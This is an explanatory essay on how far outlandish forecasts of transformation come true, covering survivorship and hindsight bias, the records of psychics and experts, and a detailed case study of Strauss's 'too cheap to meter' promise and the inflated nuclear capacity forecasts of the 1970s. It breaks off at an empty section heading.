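# Failed forecasts of transformation and the selective memory of successful ones

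## What counts as an outlandish forecast, and how memory selects among them

A transformative forecast is a prediction of a change big enough to alter how most people live, work or travel, or what humans can do. People who write about the future have often made such forecasts. Some came true and a great many did not, and people who study forecasting disagree about what that record implies for new ones.

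Two cases come up repeatedly in that disagreement. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Homes still have electricity meters. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, describes how critics of nuclear power made the phrase shorthand for overly optimistic promises.

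The other case is Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts. In January 1920 the Smithsonian Institution, which paid for his research, publicised his treatise on rockets and the prospect of sending one to the moon. An editorial writer at the *New York Times* objected that a rocket needs something better than a vacuum to push against, and that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the moon. Popular Science's *New York Times to NASA* (2009) reprinted the correction and concluded that a ridiculed idea can become reality within a few decades, and that the space entrepreneurs of the day should take note.

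Someone who meets a new forecast that sounds absurd can think of Strauss and dismiss it, or think of Goddard and take it seriously. Both anecdotes are accurate, but neither shows which case is typical. Finding that out requires counting forecasts, which requires some agreement about which ones to include.

### The terms

An outlandish forecast is one that informed people found strange or far-fetched when the forecaster made it, whatever happened later. Such a forecast need not be transformative. In 1900 an American engineer predicted that the letters C, X and Q would be obsolete by 2000, a change that would hardly have transformed anyone's life. A demographer who expects most of a country's people to move to cities within fifty years is forecasting a transformation, but one that may surprise nobody.

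The word "informed" matters in this definition. Strauss qualifies easily, since the trade journal *Electrical World* called his prediction a "delusion" at the time. Goddard is a harder case than the anecdote suggests. Launius and Coopersmith, in *Goddard and the 1920s space craze*, describe hundreds of newspaper articles, some dismissing him as a dreamer and others hailing him as the man who might make Jules Verne's moon voyage real. A *Boston Herald* front page, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, announced that his rocket might hit the moon. Rear Admiral William Sims wrote to the *Times* to say that its editorial was wrong, citing a classroom demonstration at the Naval Academy in which a suspended water bottle recoiled when the lecturer pulled its cork. Charles Abbot of the Smithsonian had judged Goddard's work "sound and ingenious" before the institution gave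 him $5,000 in 1917, according to NASA's *The Father of Modern Rocketry and the Notion of a Liquid-Fueled Rocket*. The *Times* most memorably mocked the claim that a rocket works in a vacuum, but that claim followed from Newton's laws and was not strange to people who knew physics. The trip to the moon was the outlandish part of Goddard's forecast, and opinion about it was split.

The base rate of outlandish forecasts is the share of all such forecasts that came true. Using a base rate requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one, and this choice can decide the answer. Goddard's forecast of a moon rocket belongs among forecasts of space travel, forecasts that newspapers ridiculed, and forecasts by physicists who were already building the hardware, and there is no reason to expect those three groups to have the same record.

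A hit rate is the number of correct forecasts divided by the number of forecasts that anyone can judge. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of a list of well-known futurists, gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%. He gave no figure for the designer Buckminster Fuller, who had made too few predictions to rate, and most of the social planner Jacque Fresco's predictions lay too far in the future to judge. The denominator is much harder to find than the numerator because it includes the forecasts everybody has forgotten. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), recalls some forecasts that belong in it. In 1950 the science editor of the *New York Times* expected people in 2000 to eat sweets made from sawdust and wood pulp. In 1966 *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 people would travel on ballistic missiles and only a tenth of the population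 would work.

One way to get a fair denominator is to choose the forecasts before looking at how they turned out. When the website Clearer Thinking assessed Elon Musk's predictions, its researchers searched for words such as "predict", "forecast" and "will", then checked by hand whether each result contained a real prediction. For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky asked the firm Arb Research to examine the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, on the ground that nobody had picked them out for having been right. Both methods avoid starting from the successes, but neither is perfect, since a search finds only what somebody kept.

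Calibration differs from accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches results, so that about 90% of the things she calls 90% likely happen. Someone who gives each of 1,000 outlandish ideas a 5% chance, and sees 50 of them come true, has a hit rate of only 5% but is perfectly calibrated. A low hit rate therefore counts against a forecaster only to the extent that she sounded sure. Strauss attached no number to his prediction, so a scorer has to infer his confidence from his tone.

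### Forgotten misses

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded and so stayed visible. The blog Farnam Street retells an old example from Cicero. A believer shows the sceptic Diagoras pictures of the many people who prayed to the gods and survived storms at sea. Diagoras asks where he can see pictures of the ones who were shipwrecked.

Business books provide a modern example. Scientific American's *How the Survivor Bias Distorts Reality* reports the economist Gary Smith's criticism of Jim Collins, who picked 11 "great" companies by looking back at how well they had done and then drew lessons from what they shared. From 2001 through 2012, six of the 11 did worse than the overall stock market. Smith found much the same with *In Search of Excellence*, a 1982 bestseller that listed 43 excellent companies. Of the 35 with publicly traded stock, 20 have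 since trailed the market average. About half of any group of companies might be expected to trail the average, so investors could learn almost nothing from either list.

Suppose people make 1,000 outlandish forecasts and 50 come true, a base rate of 5%. Later generations recall 80% of the hits, because each hit became part of the world and has a founding story, but only 10% of the misses. They therefore remember 40 hits and 95 misses, which makes the base rate look close to 30%. That is about six times the true rate, even though nobody has lied or misremembered any single case.

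The remembered odds equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the recall rate for hits to the recall rate for misses. Here the true odds are 1 to 19 and the ratio is 8, so the remembered odds are 8 to 19. Only the ratio matters, so a society that recalls 8% of its hits and 1% of its misses would also remember a 30% success rate. The result is very sensitive to how thoroughly people forget misses. If they recall 80% of the hits but only 1% of the misses, they remember 40 hits and about 10 misses, and outlandish forecasts seem to come true four times in five.

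The recall rates in this example are invented, and people may not remember hits more often than misses. Strauss's phrase is famous because it failed. If people mostly remembered the funny failures, recalling 80% of misses and 10% of hits, they would remember 5 hits and 760 misses and put the base rate below 1%. Finding out which kind people remember more often, and by how much, would take data on what they recall.

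### Two questions that sound alike

Even someone who remembered every forecast could make a second mistake by confusing the share of actual transformations that had sounded strange beforehand with the share of strange forecasts that come true. These two shares can be very different.

Suppose that 80 of 100 real transformations had sounded outlandish to informed people beforehand, and that people made 1,600 outlandish forecasts over the same period, of which only those 80 came true. (For simplicity, the example counts one forecast per transformation.) Then 80% of the transformations had sounded outlandish, but only 5% of the outlandish forecasts came true. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that sounding outlandish is no objection to a forecast. A list of successes that were mocked beforehand, however long, bears on the first percentage but leaves the second unknown, because it omits the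 1,520 failures.

The 80% figure doesn't show that sounding strange is no mark against a forecast, because it leaves out how often sober forecasts came true. If the other 20 transformations came from 100 sober forecasts, those forecasts had a hit rate of 20%, compared with 5% for the outlandish ones. Strangeness would then be a warning sign, and outlandish forecasts would have predicted most of the transformations only because people made so many of them.

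A planner who ignores every forecast that sounds outlandish will be unprepared for 80 of the 100 transformations, so planners have good reason to keep an open mind. That doesn't justify investing in such forecasts, because an investor who believes all of them will be wrong 1,520 times out of 1,600.

### Strange by whose standards

All of this assumes that someone can sort past forecasts into the outlandish and the ordinary. That requires judging how a forecast looked before anyone knew the result, which people do badly. Once they know how something turned out, they think it was more predictable than it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

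*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic experiments from 1975. Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had really happened, but each group was told a different outcome, so three of the four reports were false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

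Students who had not read a report of the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won, which was false, raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with 24 reported outcomes in all, and the report raised the estimate for every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It changed the odds most for the outcomes that had seemed least likely. This is a problem for anyone studying outlandish forecasts, because the successful ones are by definition forecasts of unlikely outcomes that happened.

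Fischhoff told a new set of students to answer as they would have without the report, but their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had never seen one. Another set, asked to guess how students elsewhere who had not seen a report had answered, erred in the same direction by 8.7 points. This second task resembles that of a modern reader trying to judge how the idea of a moon rocket struck an educated person in 1920.

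People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the probabilities of possible results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao, and later asked them without warning to recall their estimates. About three-quarters tended to recall giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. For events that had not happened, 57% tended to recall giving lower probabilities than they had, which is not far from an even split.

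FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, with 890 participants and a sizeable average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two attempts failed. The later one, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found a pooled effect of only 0.12. The two failures have similar designs and report their results in almost the same words, so they may not be independent. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) says that later studies found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings. The safest reading is that the bias exists and that its size varies a good deal with the task.

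A memory that favours successes raises the apparent hit rate of old outlandish forecasts, while hindsight bias lowers it. A reader who has grown up with satellites will tend to find Goddard's idea less strange than people did in 1920, and Strauss's promise probably sounds sillier now than it did in 1954. If today's reader decides which forecasts were outlandish, some successes will be left out and some failures included. If 20 of the 50 hits in the earlier example now look ordinary, the remaining 30 hits among 980 forecasts give a rate of about 3%, compared with the true rate of 5%. The two errors may not cancel.

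Fischhoff reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. For forecasts, this means reading what informed people wrote at the time, including those who, like Admiral Sims, were not laughing. The date also matters, because the same forecast could be outlandish in one year and fairly respectable in another. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Luke Muehlhauser gives his impression that very few leading intellectuals in 1955 thought human-level machine intelligence technologically feasible, and that a much greater proportion did by 1980.

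### Three positions

Sceptics hold that outlandish forecasts mostly fail, so a new one deserves a low probability until its author supports it with more than conviction. Defenders reply that many real transformations sounded absurd to informed people beforehand, so absurdity is a poor reason to reject a forecast. A third group thinks that such forecasts tend to be right about the direction of change and wrong about the date. If so, the verdict on them depends heavily on whether scorers require the event by the forecast date or give credit for late or partial fulfilment.

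## The sceptics' case that strange forecasts mostly fail

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to persuade the economist Tyler Cowen that artificial intelligence might well transform the world this century. Cowen published the argument on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). Karnofsky cited expert surveys and extrapolations of economic growth, and could not see how anyone could put the probability below about one in three. He denied that people who make such forecasts face a "giant burden of proof".

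In one of his objections, Cowen asked how good past thinkers had been at predicting the future. *The track record of futurists seems fine* quotes his warning not to look only at people who became famous for a few big successes.

This objection is powerful because a sceptic can raise it without finding anything wrong with the forecast. Anyone can ask how often similar forecasts have come true, including the many people who can't check a model of computing costs. As Karnofsky fairly puts it, even if we can't find the weak point in an argument about the distant future, perhaps we should doubt our ability to say anything meaningful about it. Cowen's warning about fame matters because one spectacular hit is weak evidence of skill. Someone who constantly makes wild forecasts is more likely to get one right than a careful person who makes few, and will look like a prophet to anyone who sees only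 the hit.

### Bozo the Clown and Jeane Dixon

People who defend a strange forecast often mention someone like Goddard. The astronomer Carl Sagan answered this argument in his book *Broca's Brain*, quoted in Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes*. People laughed at Columbus, at the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and at the Wright brothers, he wrote, "But they also laughed at Bozo the clown", a character from children's television. The longer extract on Quotewise shows that he was responding to proponents of "borderline beliefs" who met criticism by pointing to ridiculed geniuses of the past.

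Sagan's remark shows only that ridicule is no evidence of genius, which may be less than people who repeat it suppose. He gave no ratio of clowns to geniuses, so anyone who concludes that ridiculed forecasts usually fail has to show that the clowns far outnumber the geniuses.

The mathematician John Allen Paulos named one reason people forget failed forecasts the Jeane Dixon effect, after an American astrologer (1918–1997). The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Jeane Dixon & the Jeane Dixon effect* defines it as the mass media's tendency to hype a psychic's few correct predictions and forget the much more numerous wrong ones.

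Dixon owed her reputation to the assassination of President Kennedy. In 1956 *Parade* magazine reported her view that a Democrat would win the 1960 election and would be assassinated or die in office, "though not necessarily in his first term". This was less daring than it sounds because, as Tuerkheimer and Vyse (1997) point out in *The Book of Predictions Fifteen Years Later*, every twenty years from 1840 the country had elected a president who died in office. Based on twentieth-century experience, the magician Milbourne Christopher put the odds against her prophecy at only 7 to 3. In 1960 she predicted that Kennedy would lose.

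She also predicted that the Third World War would begin in 1958, that cancer would be cured in 1967 and that the Soviets would reach the moon first. The Straight Dope credits her with about a dozen hits, mostly vague, among hundreds of predictions that were wholly false. If "hundreds" means as few as 200, her hit rate was about 6%.

Forecasters' reputations can be much better than their records. Skeptical Inquirer (1983) checked a group of psychics whose published "past records" listed them as right more than two-thirds of the time. Of the 25 predictions they made for the period from 1979 to June 1982, one was right and 19 were flatly wrong. If their earlier predictions were equally bad, selective memory alone could explain the published figure only if each hit was about 48 times as likely to be remembered as each miss. Generous scoring probably also raised the figure.

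### Goodyear's moving sidewalks

The failures of psychics tell us little about engineers or companies. In *Megamistakes* (1989), the marketing professor Steven Schnaars examined technological forecasts from the preceding decades, many of them made by large corporations with money at stake. Only about 20% proved accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book.

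Jim Carroll (2022), himself a futurist, reprints one of Schnaars's cases. In 1972 the Industrial Products Division of the tyre company Goodyear believed it had found a growing market for moving sidewalks. Its "Speedwalk" was meant to carry shoppers around downtown areas that had banned cars, and the company was confident that moving sidewalks would be a $6-billion-a-year industry in the 1980s. This did not happen, although the machine posed no great difficulty and travellers now ride similar ones in airports.

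Schnaars blamed failures like this on forecasters' fascination with new technology. They saw what a device could do but didn't ask what it would cost, or whether enough people wanted it at that price. In one of his examples, makers of fax machines expected a boom, but for some twenty years the machines were too expensive for what they did. Then prices fell, performance improved, and sales reached nearly 300,000 units in 1987. Schnaars advised forecasters to test their assumptions with "hard market questions" about the present. He also found no evidence for the common belief that technological change is accelerating.

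In *Back to the future again*, another review of the book, Woudhuysen (1989) noted that old promises recur. Design critics in 1989 were excited about factories that would customise each product at no extra cost, but Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, had already put cheap one-of-a-kind manufacture on his list of "very likely" innovations in 1967.

The 20% figure could well be too low. Schnaars was writing a book about mistakes, which the Monitor's reviewer describes as a reassessment of forecasts that "promised bright futures and went nowhere", and an author with that subject will tend to notice failures. Schnaars also found that forecasts about computing were often right or only a little too optimistic, so an average over all technologies may be a poor guide to any one of them.

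Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scientist who has written dozens of books on energy and technology, came to a similar view in *Invention and Innovation* (2023). His examples disappointed in different ways. Leaded petrol was a commercial success but poisoned people. Airships and supersonic airliners flew, but they never took over long-distance travel as their promoters had expected. Controlled nuclear fusion has been promised for generations and still powers no homes. Smil argues that promoters and journalists present early results as imminent revolutions, and that the rapid progress of computer chips has misled people about how fast other technologies improve. Crops, engines and power stations tend to improve by a few per cent a year. He chose his cases to illustrate the argument, so they can't be used to calculate how often forecasts succeed. They do support Schnaars's diagnosis, because in several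 of them engineers built a working machine and the forecast still failed.

### The argument laid out

Put together, the sceptics' case runs roughly as follows.

1. Most outlandish forecasts of the past failed.
2. The successes that people remember do not show otherwise, because people remember successes much better than failures.
3. Many authors of the failures were clever, well informed and sure of themselves, so these qualities in the author of a new forecast do not set it apart.
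4. A new outlandish forecast belongs in the same reference class as the old ones.

Therefore a new outlandish forecast is probably false, and its author has to offer something that the failures lacked.

Anyone who accepts the premises should accept the conclusion. But sceptics usually also want to claim that a forecast's strangeness is itself a reason to doubt it, which does not follow unless strange forecasts fail more often than ordinary ones, as they did in the earlier invented example of 5% against 20%. Dixon's prophecies and Smil's airships show only that strange forecasts often fail.

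Schnaars's figure supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because many of the forecasts he counted weren't outlandish. A manufacturer that expected to sell a lot of fax machines was making an ordinary business projection. If four in five such projections went wrong, the book is partly evidence that ordinary forecasts often fail too.

### Ordinary forecasts fail too

In 1983 Vincent DeVita, the director of the US National Cancer Institute, said that annual cancer deaths could fall by almost half by 2000. They fell by less than 10%, according to National Journal. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of Kahn's 100 "very likely" innovations good and timely. The first reply to the sceptics is that forecasts of continuity go wrong as well. EUISS lists the assumption that tomorrow will be a lot like today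 as a common error. Its example is Francis Fukuyama's 1989 essay "The End of History?", in which he expected liberal democracy to be the endpoint of ideological evolution.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, imagines a conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected human-level machine intelligence for about 2010. Yudkowsky's character objects that the future is famously hard to predict. Moravec's character complains that this is an argument against any forecast, and Yudkowsky's character agrees, calling it "a fully general counterargument against futurism". If that is right, the sceptics' argument applies to long-range forecasts in general and gives no particular reason to doubt strange ones.

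The reply does not make any strange forecast more probable. Somebody who doubted that people would live on the moon by 2000 did not need to predict what would happen instead. Fukuyama's mistake about liberal democracy is no reason to expect sweets made from sawdust. The sceptics can still conclude that strange forecasts mostly fail, and the reply casts doubt only on the idea that strangeness is what makes them improbable.

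When informed people call a forecast far-fetched, they usually have grounds, such as a physical limit or a ruinous cost. Unless their judgement is worthless, the forecasts they reject should fail more often than the ones they find reasonable. The disagreement is about how much more often, and settling it requires data on failure rates.

*The Book of Predictions*, a 1981 compilation by the novelist Irving Wallace and two of his children, collected dated predictions from psychics and experts. Tuerkheimer and Vyse checked all 93 predictions that seven psychics had made for the years up to 1996, and 51 by seven experts, including a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Only 6% of the psychics' predictions came true, compared with 16% of the experts'. Counting predictions that came true late or in part raised the rates to 14% and 35%. Only the second gap was statistically significant.

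Both the experts and the psychics mostly failed, but the psychics did worse by a factor of more than two. Tuerkheimer and Vyse think this was partly because the experts made fewer predictions and kept to their own fields, while the psychics tried to dazzle. One psychic, for example, predicted an underground railway between Dallas and Chicago by 1992.

This is weak support for the sceptics, because the psychics and the experts differed in knowledge as well as in the strangeness of their predictions. The label "psychic" is also a poor guide to how strange a prediction was. One of the psychics' few correct predictions was that India and Pakistan would fight by 1985, which was hardly outlandish, since they had already fought three wars. One of the experts' correct predictions, by the engineer Eldon Byrd, was that the Soviet Union would cease to be a world power, which plenty of informed people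 would have found far-fetched in 1981.

A better test would compare strange and ordinary forecasts by the same people, chosen before anyone looked at the results. The two sets would have to cover similar periods and be equally precise, because an ordinary forecast can be too safe to be informative. Robert Heinlein's correct predictions, for example, include one that nobody would invent time travel. Raters would also have to judge how strange each forecast was from what people wrote at the time. *The track record of futurists seems fine* rated how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its day, but it did so decades later, which leaves room for hindsight bias.

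To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 6% and 16%, a researcher would need about 180 strange forecasts and 180 ordinary ones. That is feasible, since Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to verify at least 400 old forecasts and to test whether method, time frame or subject area made any difference to accuracy. A researcher could add strangeness to such an analysis. If strange forecasts came true about as often as ordinary ones, a sceptic could still assign a new strange forecast a low probability, but would have to assign the same probability to comparable ordinary forecasts.

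## Nuclear electricity too cheap to meter

Strauss made his promise in New York on 16 September 1954, at the twentieth anniversary of the National Association of Science Writers. After listing what scientists had achieved in "15 short years", such as turning one element into another and following tracer atoms through living cells, he described what the next generation might expect. Its members would have unmetered electricity, know great regional famines "only as matters of history", travel over the seas, under them and through the air at great speed and with little danger, and live far longer than their parents as people came to understand ageing.

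Strauss set no date for these predictions, but a child born that year is now about 72, so they can be judged. Terzic (2018), in *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*, an opinion piece for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, judged much of the passage true. That is too generous on famine. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people, and although later famines have killed far fewer, UN-backed monitors confirmed famine in Sudan in 2024 and in Gaza in 2025. Strauss was right about air travel, which became faster and much safer, but only navies travel under the sea in any numbers, unless railway tunnels count. American life expectancy at birth has risen from about 70 years to about 79, a large gain but perhaps not "far longer", and biologists still argue about what causes ageing. Strauss might get credit for three of the four predictions under lenient scoring, but only for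 air travel under strict scoring.

Terzic defends the electricity forecast too. Strauss said that nobody would bother to measure power, not that it would be free. New York at the time charged households a flat fee for water, and Strauss himself compared electricity with water in a radio interview a few days after the speech. If, as Terzic assumes, nuclear fuel makes up 4 to 5% of the cost of generating power, and generation 40% of a household's bill, then fuel accounts for about 2% of the bill, roughly what metering might cost. But his argument has a gap, because households that pay a flat fee have little reason to switch anything off, so the utility has to build more power stations, which are the expensive part of nuclear power.

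### Fission or fusion

Strauss did not name the source of this power. Commercial nuclear plants run on fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. Fusion joins light atoms, and in 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a secret programme, Project Sherwood, to generate power from it. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, argued that Strauss had fusion in mind and could not say so. It cited his son, former AEC staff and a biographer. If the Forum was right, his forecast was not about the fission plants that the industry went on to build.

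Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes on the NRC website that he searched Strauss's papers for evidence that the speech referred to fusion and found none. Staff suggestions for the speech dealt with the civilian reactor programme and other current business. Because the fusion programme was secret, its absence from the papers proves little, but the radio interview is stronger evidence. Reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, and he replied that power too cheap to meter might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called it a "very" long-range prospect. If he had secretly been promising fusion, he would probably not have become so much more pessimistic once he could discuss it.

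Wellock concludes that Strauss meant fission but was speaking for himself. "A serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions," Strauss told the science writers, before making some as a private person. The AEC's official programme that year was much more modest. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) records that Strauss had announced a plan to build five experimental reactors in five years.

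### Hardly anyone else believed it

Most people who had studied the question expected nuclear power to be expensive. In 1948 an AEC report to Congress, written by a group that included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, warned against "unwarranted optimism". In 1953 a joint study by four groups of companies concluded that no reactor built in the very near future would pay its way on electricity alone. Makhijani and Saleska (1996), in *The Nuclear Power Deception*, collected these studies and found none from the 1940s or 1950s that forecast cheap nuclear power in the near future. Both are critics of nuclear power, but the people they cite were not. C. G. Suits, director of research at General Electric, which later sold reactors, called it "expensive power, not cheap power as the public has been led to believe". He added that talk of the atom freeing mankind from toil would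 draw "loud guffaws" in some of the laboratories working on it. The 1996 book dates the remark to December 1950, while Makhijani (2004) dates it to 1951.

These studies dealt mostly with the near future, whereas Strauss was talking about the next generation. Some accepted that nuclear power might one day compete with coal. Other forecasts were optimistic. A hastily assembled 1946 report encouraged businesses to expect good results, and William Laurence, the *New York Times* science reporter who attended the speech, wrote that within a decade nuclear fuel would be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete.

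But nuclear power could compete with coal without being too cheap to meter. In 1954 American households and small businesses paid about 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, of which coal accounted for about 0.4 cents. The rest paid for generators, power lines and other things that a nuclear utility would also need. Makhijani and Saleska calculate that even with free fuel and a reactor that cost no more than a coal boiler, the price would have fallen only to 2.3 cents, or 85% of what people were paying. The president of one utility, Cleveland Electric Illuminating, called the phrase "a myth" at the time because fuel was such a small part of the bill.

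Even the public seems to have been unmoved. Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 4* cites a 1953 University of Michigan survey that found broad pessimism about the peaceful uses of atomic energy. "Nobody took Strauss' statement very seriously," the former AEC commissioner James Ramey said later. The phrase was never a consensus forecast, and the informed people who dismissed it were right. It is poor evidence for critics who say that nuclear experts as a group made absurd promises, because the experts' worst forecasts came twenty years later and sounded quite sensible.

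### The forecasts officials stood behind

Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1975, set out the official expectations. The world then had about 92 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity; one large reactor supplies about 1 GW. The IAEA's "most likely" figure for 2000 was 3,600 GW, close to 40% of the world's expected generating capacity. Actual nuclear capacity in 2000 was about 350 GW.

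| Forecast of capacity in 2000 | Area | Forecast (GW) | Actual (GW) | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, December 1974 | US | 850–1,400 | about 98 | 9–14 |
| AEC's low figure, as revised in 1975 | US | 625 | about 98 | 6 |
| Expectations before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 | US | 340 | about 98 | 3.5 |
| AEC, December 1974 | World | 2,450–3,950 | about 350 | 7–11 |
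| IAEA, 1974–75, most likely | World | 3,600 | about 350 | 10 |
| IAEA, 1980 | World | 1,030–1,650 | about 350 | 3–5 |

The 1975 revision comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the 340 GW figure from GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, and the 1980 range from a table in the IAEA bulletin. Every forecast in that table, including the low estimates, was at least roughly three times too high.

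Forecasts also went wrong over shorter horizons. Goodman and Krymm list successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980. The forecast made in 1962 was 40 GW, the one made in 1971 was 151 GW, and the one made in 1974 was 102 GW. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 GW. The oldest forecast in the list was the most accurate, although it was made eighteen years ahead, when the industry barely existed. Forecasters did worse as orders grew rapidly.

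By March 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission counted 207 American units in operation, under construction or on order, with 197.5 GW of total capacity. The country ended up with about half that capacity because utilities cancelled 121 reactors after 1974. Even in a scenario from GAO's 1979 study in which the government issued no new construction permits, capacity peaked at 152 GW, about 50% more than the country reached.

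The forecasters' reasoning was reasonable. Electricity use in industrial countries had been growing by 7 to 8% a year, and planners expected this to continue for the rest of the century. After the price of oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, nuclear fuel cost at most 4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, against 16 for fuel oil. Goodman and Krymm calculated that the saving would repay a nuclear plant's extra construction cost within three or four years. They wrote that, on strictly economic grounds, nearly all new large stations might be nuclear from 1980 on. They then lowered this estimate to allow for problems of finance, licensing and public acceptance, but their forecast was still ten times too high.

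Lane (1977) gathered American nuclear forecasts at Oak Ridge for *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* and found them too far apart to average. The forecasts for 2000 ranged from 3 quads (quadrillion British thermal units, a measure of heat) in a Ford Foundation scenario built around saving energy to 94 quads in a scenario by the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. Lane settled on 43.7 quads. The actual figure was about 8 quads, and the closest forecast was another Ford Foundation scenario, at 11.

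Lane expected the United States to generate 6,200 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000, with 4,160 billion, or 67%, coming from nuclear plants. It actually generated about 3,800 billion, of which about 750 billion, or 20%, was nuclear. His nuclear figure was about 5.5 times too high because he overestimated total generation by a factor of 1.6 and the nuclear share by a factor of 3.4. The fact that demand grew more slowly than he expected therefore explains a good part of the error, but less than half. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences shows that several models from the early 1970s also put American energy use in 2000 far too high.

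Forecasters corrected themselves slowly. The IAEA's low estimates kept shrinking from 1980 to 1987 (IAEA 1989). Some later forecasts proved too low, including the International Energy Agency's 2000 projection of 323 GW for 2020, quoted in World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*.

### Why costs rose instead of falling

Part of the later rise in reactor prices was a correction, because General Electric and Westinghouse had sold early reactors at a loss for fear that a rival technology would overtake theirs. According to the magazine Resources, the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey was the first in the United States that a company decided to build in the expectation that it would compete on cost. In 1967, Resources reported that utilities had planned 30 more plants in the first nine and a half months of that year. Makhijani and Saleska estimate that between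 1963 and 1967 utilities ordered about 45% of the nuclear capacity the country eventually built.

Nuclear fuel is cheap, so most of the expense of a nuclear plant is in building it, and the owner has to borrow most of that money years before selling any power. Higher construction costs or interest rates therefore hurt a nuclear plant more than one that burns oil. In the mid-1970s both were high. AEC studies found that large nuclear plants started in 1973 cost three times as much to build as those started in 1967. The cost of coal plants also tripled, so nuclear technology cannot have been the only cause.

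Construction also took longer. A plant started in 1967 took about five years, while one started in mid-1974 was expected to take nine. Suppose a plant needs $1 billion of labour and materials, spent evenly, and the utility borrows at 10%. The utility would owe about $1.28 billion after five years of building and about $1.58 billion after nine. The extra four years add nearly a quarter to the cost, before counting inflation in wages and materials.

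Safety rules were one reason for the delay. The AEC had licensed large reactors before settling some basic questions, especially what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water and the core melted. Its own safety advisers had raised this problem, but it got close attention only after long public hearings in the early 1970s. Regulators then imposed new requirements on plants that utilities had already designed or built, which made the changes expensive. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 strengthened the case for such rules and weakened investors' confidence.

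Slower demand growth made all of this worse. Utilities had ordered plants expecting demand to double every ten years. When it didn't, they postponed some plants, which added interest costs, and abandoned others. Makhijani and Saleska estimate that about $44 billion, in 1990 dollars, was lost on cancelled plants.

### Did politics stop it?

Defenders of nuclear power reply that the technology worked and that its opponents stopped it. They say protesters frightened the public, sometimes by talking as if a power station could explode like a bomb, and regulators responded with rules that made plants slow and expensive to build. If so, the forecasters were right about the engineering and failed only to foresee a political campaign.

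France is the best evidence for this reply. According to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear policy, the state utility EDF cancelled none of its orders while other countries were cancelling theirs. By 2000 nuclear plants supplied about three-quarters of French electricity, a larger share than Lane had expected in the United States. A determined government could evidently build nuclear power on the scale that American forecasters had thought likely.

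Even so, politics cannot explain the whole error. French officials forecast in 1973 that the country would use 750 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000, but it used 430 billion, so EDF, which kept building, ended up with more plants than it needed. In the United States, cancellations exceeded new orders by nine in 1975 and 1976, well before Three Mile Island. The American industry had also begun with strong political support, including public money and a legal limit on its liability for accidents. Forecasting capacity means forecasting what people will decide to build. Goodman and Krymm knew this, and wrote that the effect of safety worries on public acceptance remained to be judged.

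Blaming politics is an even weaker defense of Strauss's forecast. Even without protesters and safety rules, households would have had to pay for the wires, and homes in France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, still have meters.

### Nuclear cost and fusion in 2026

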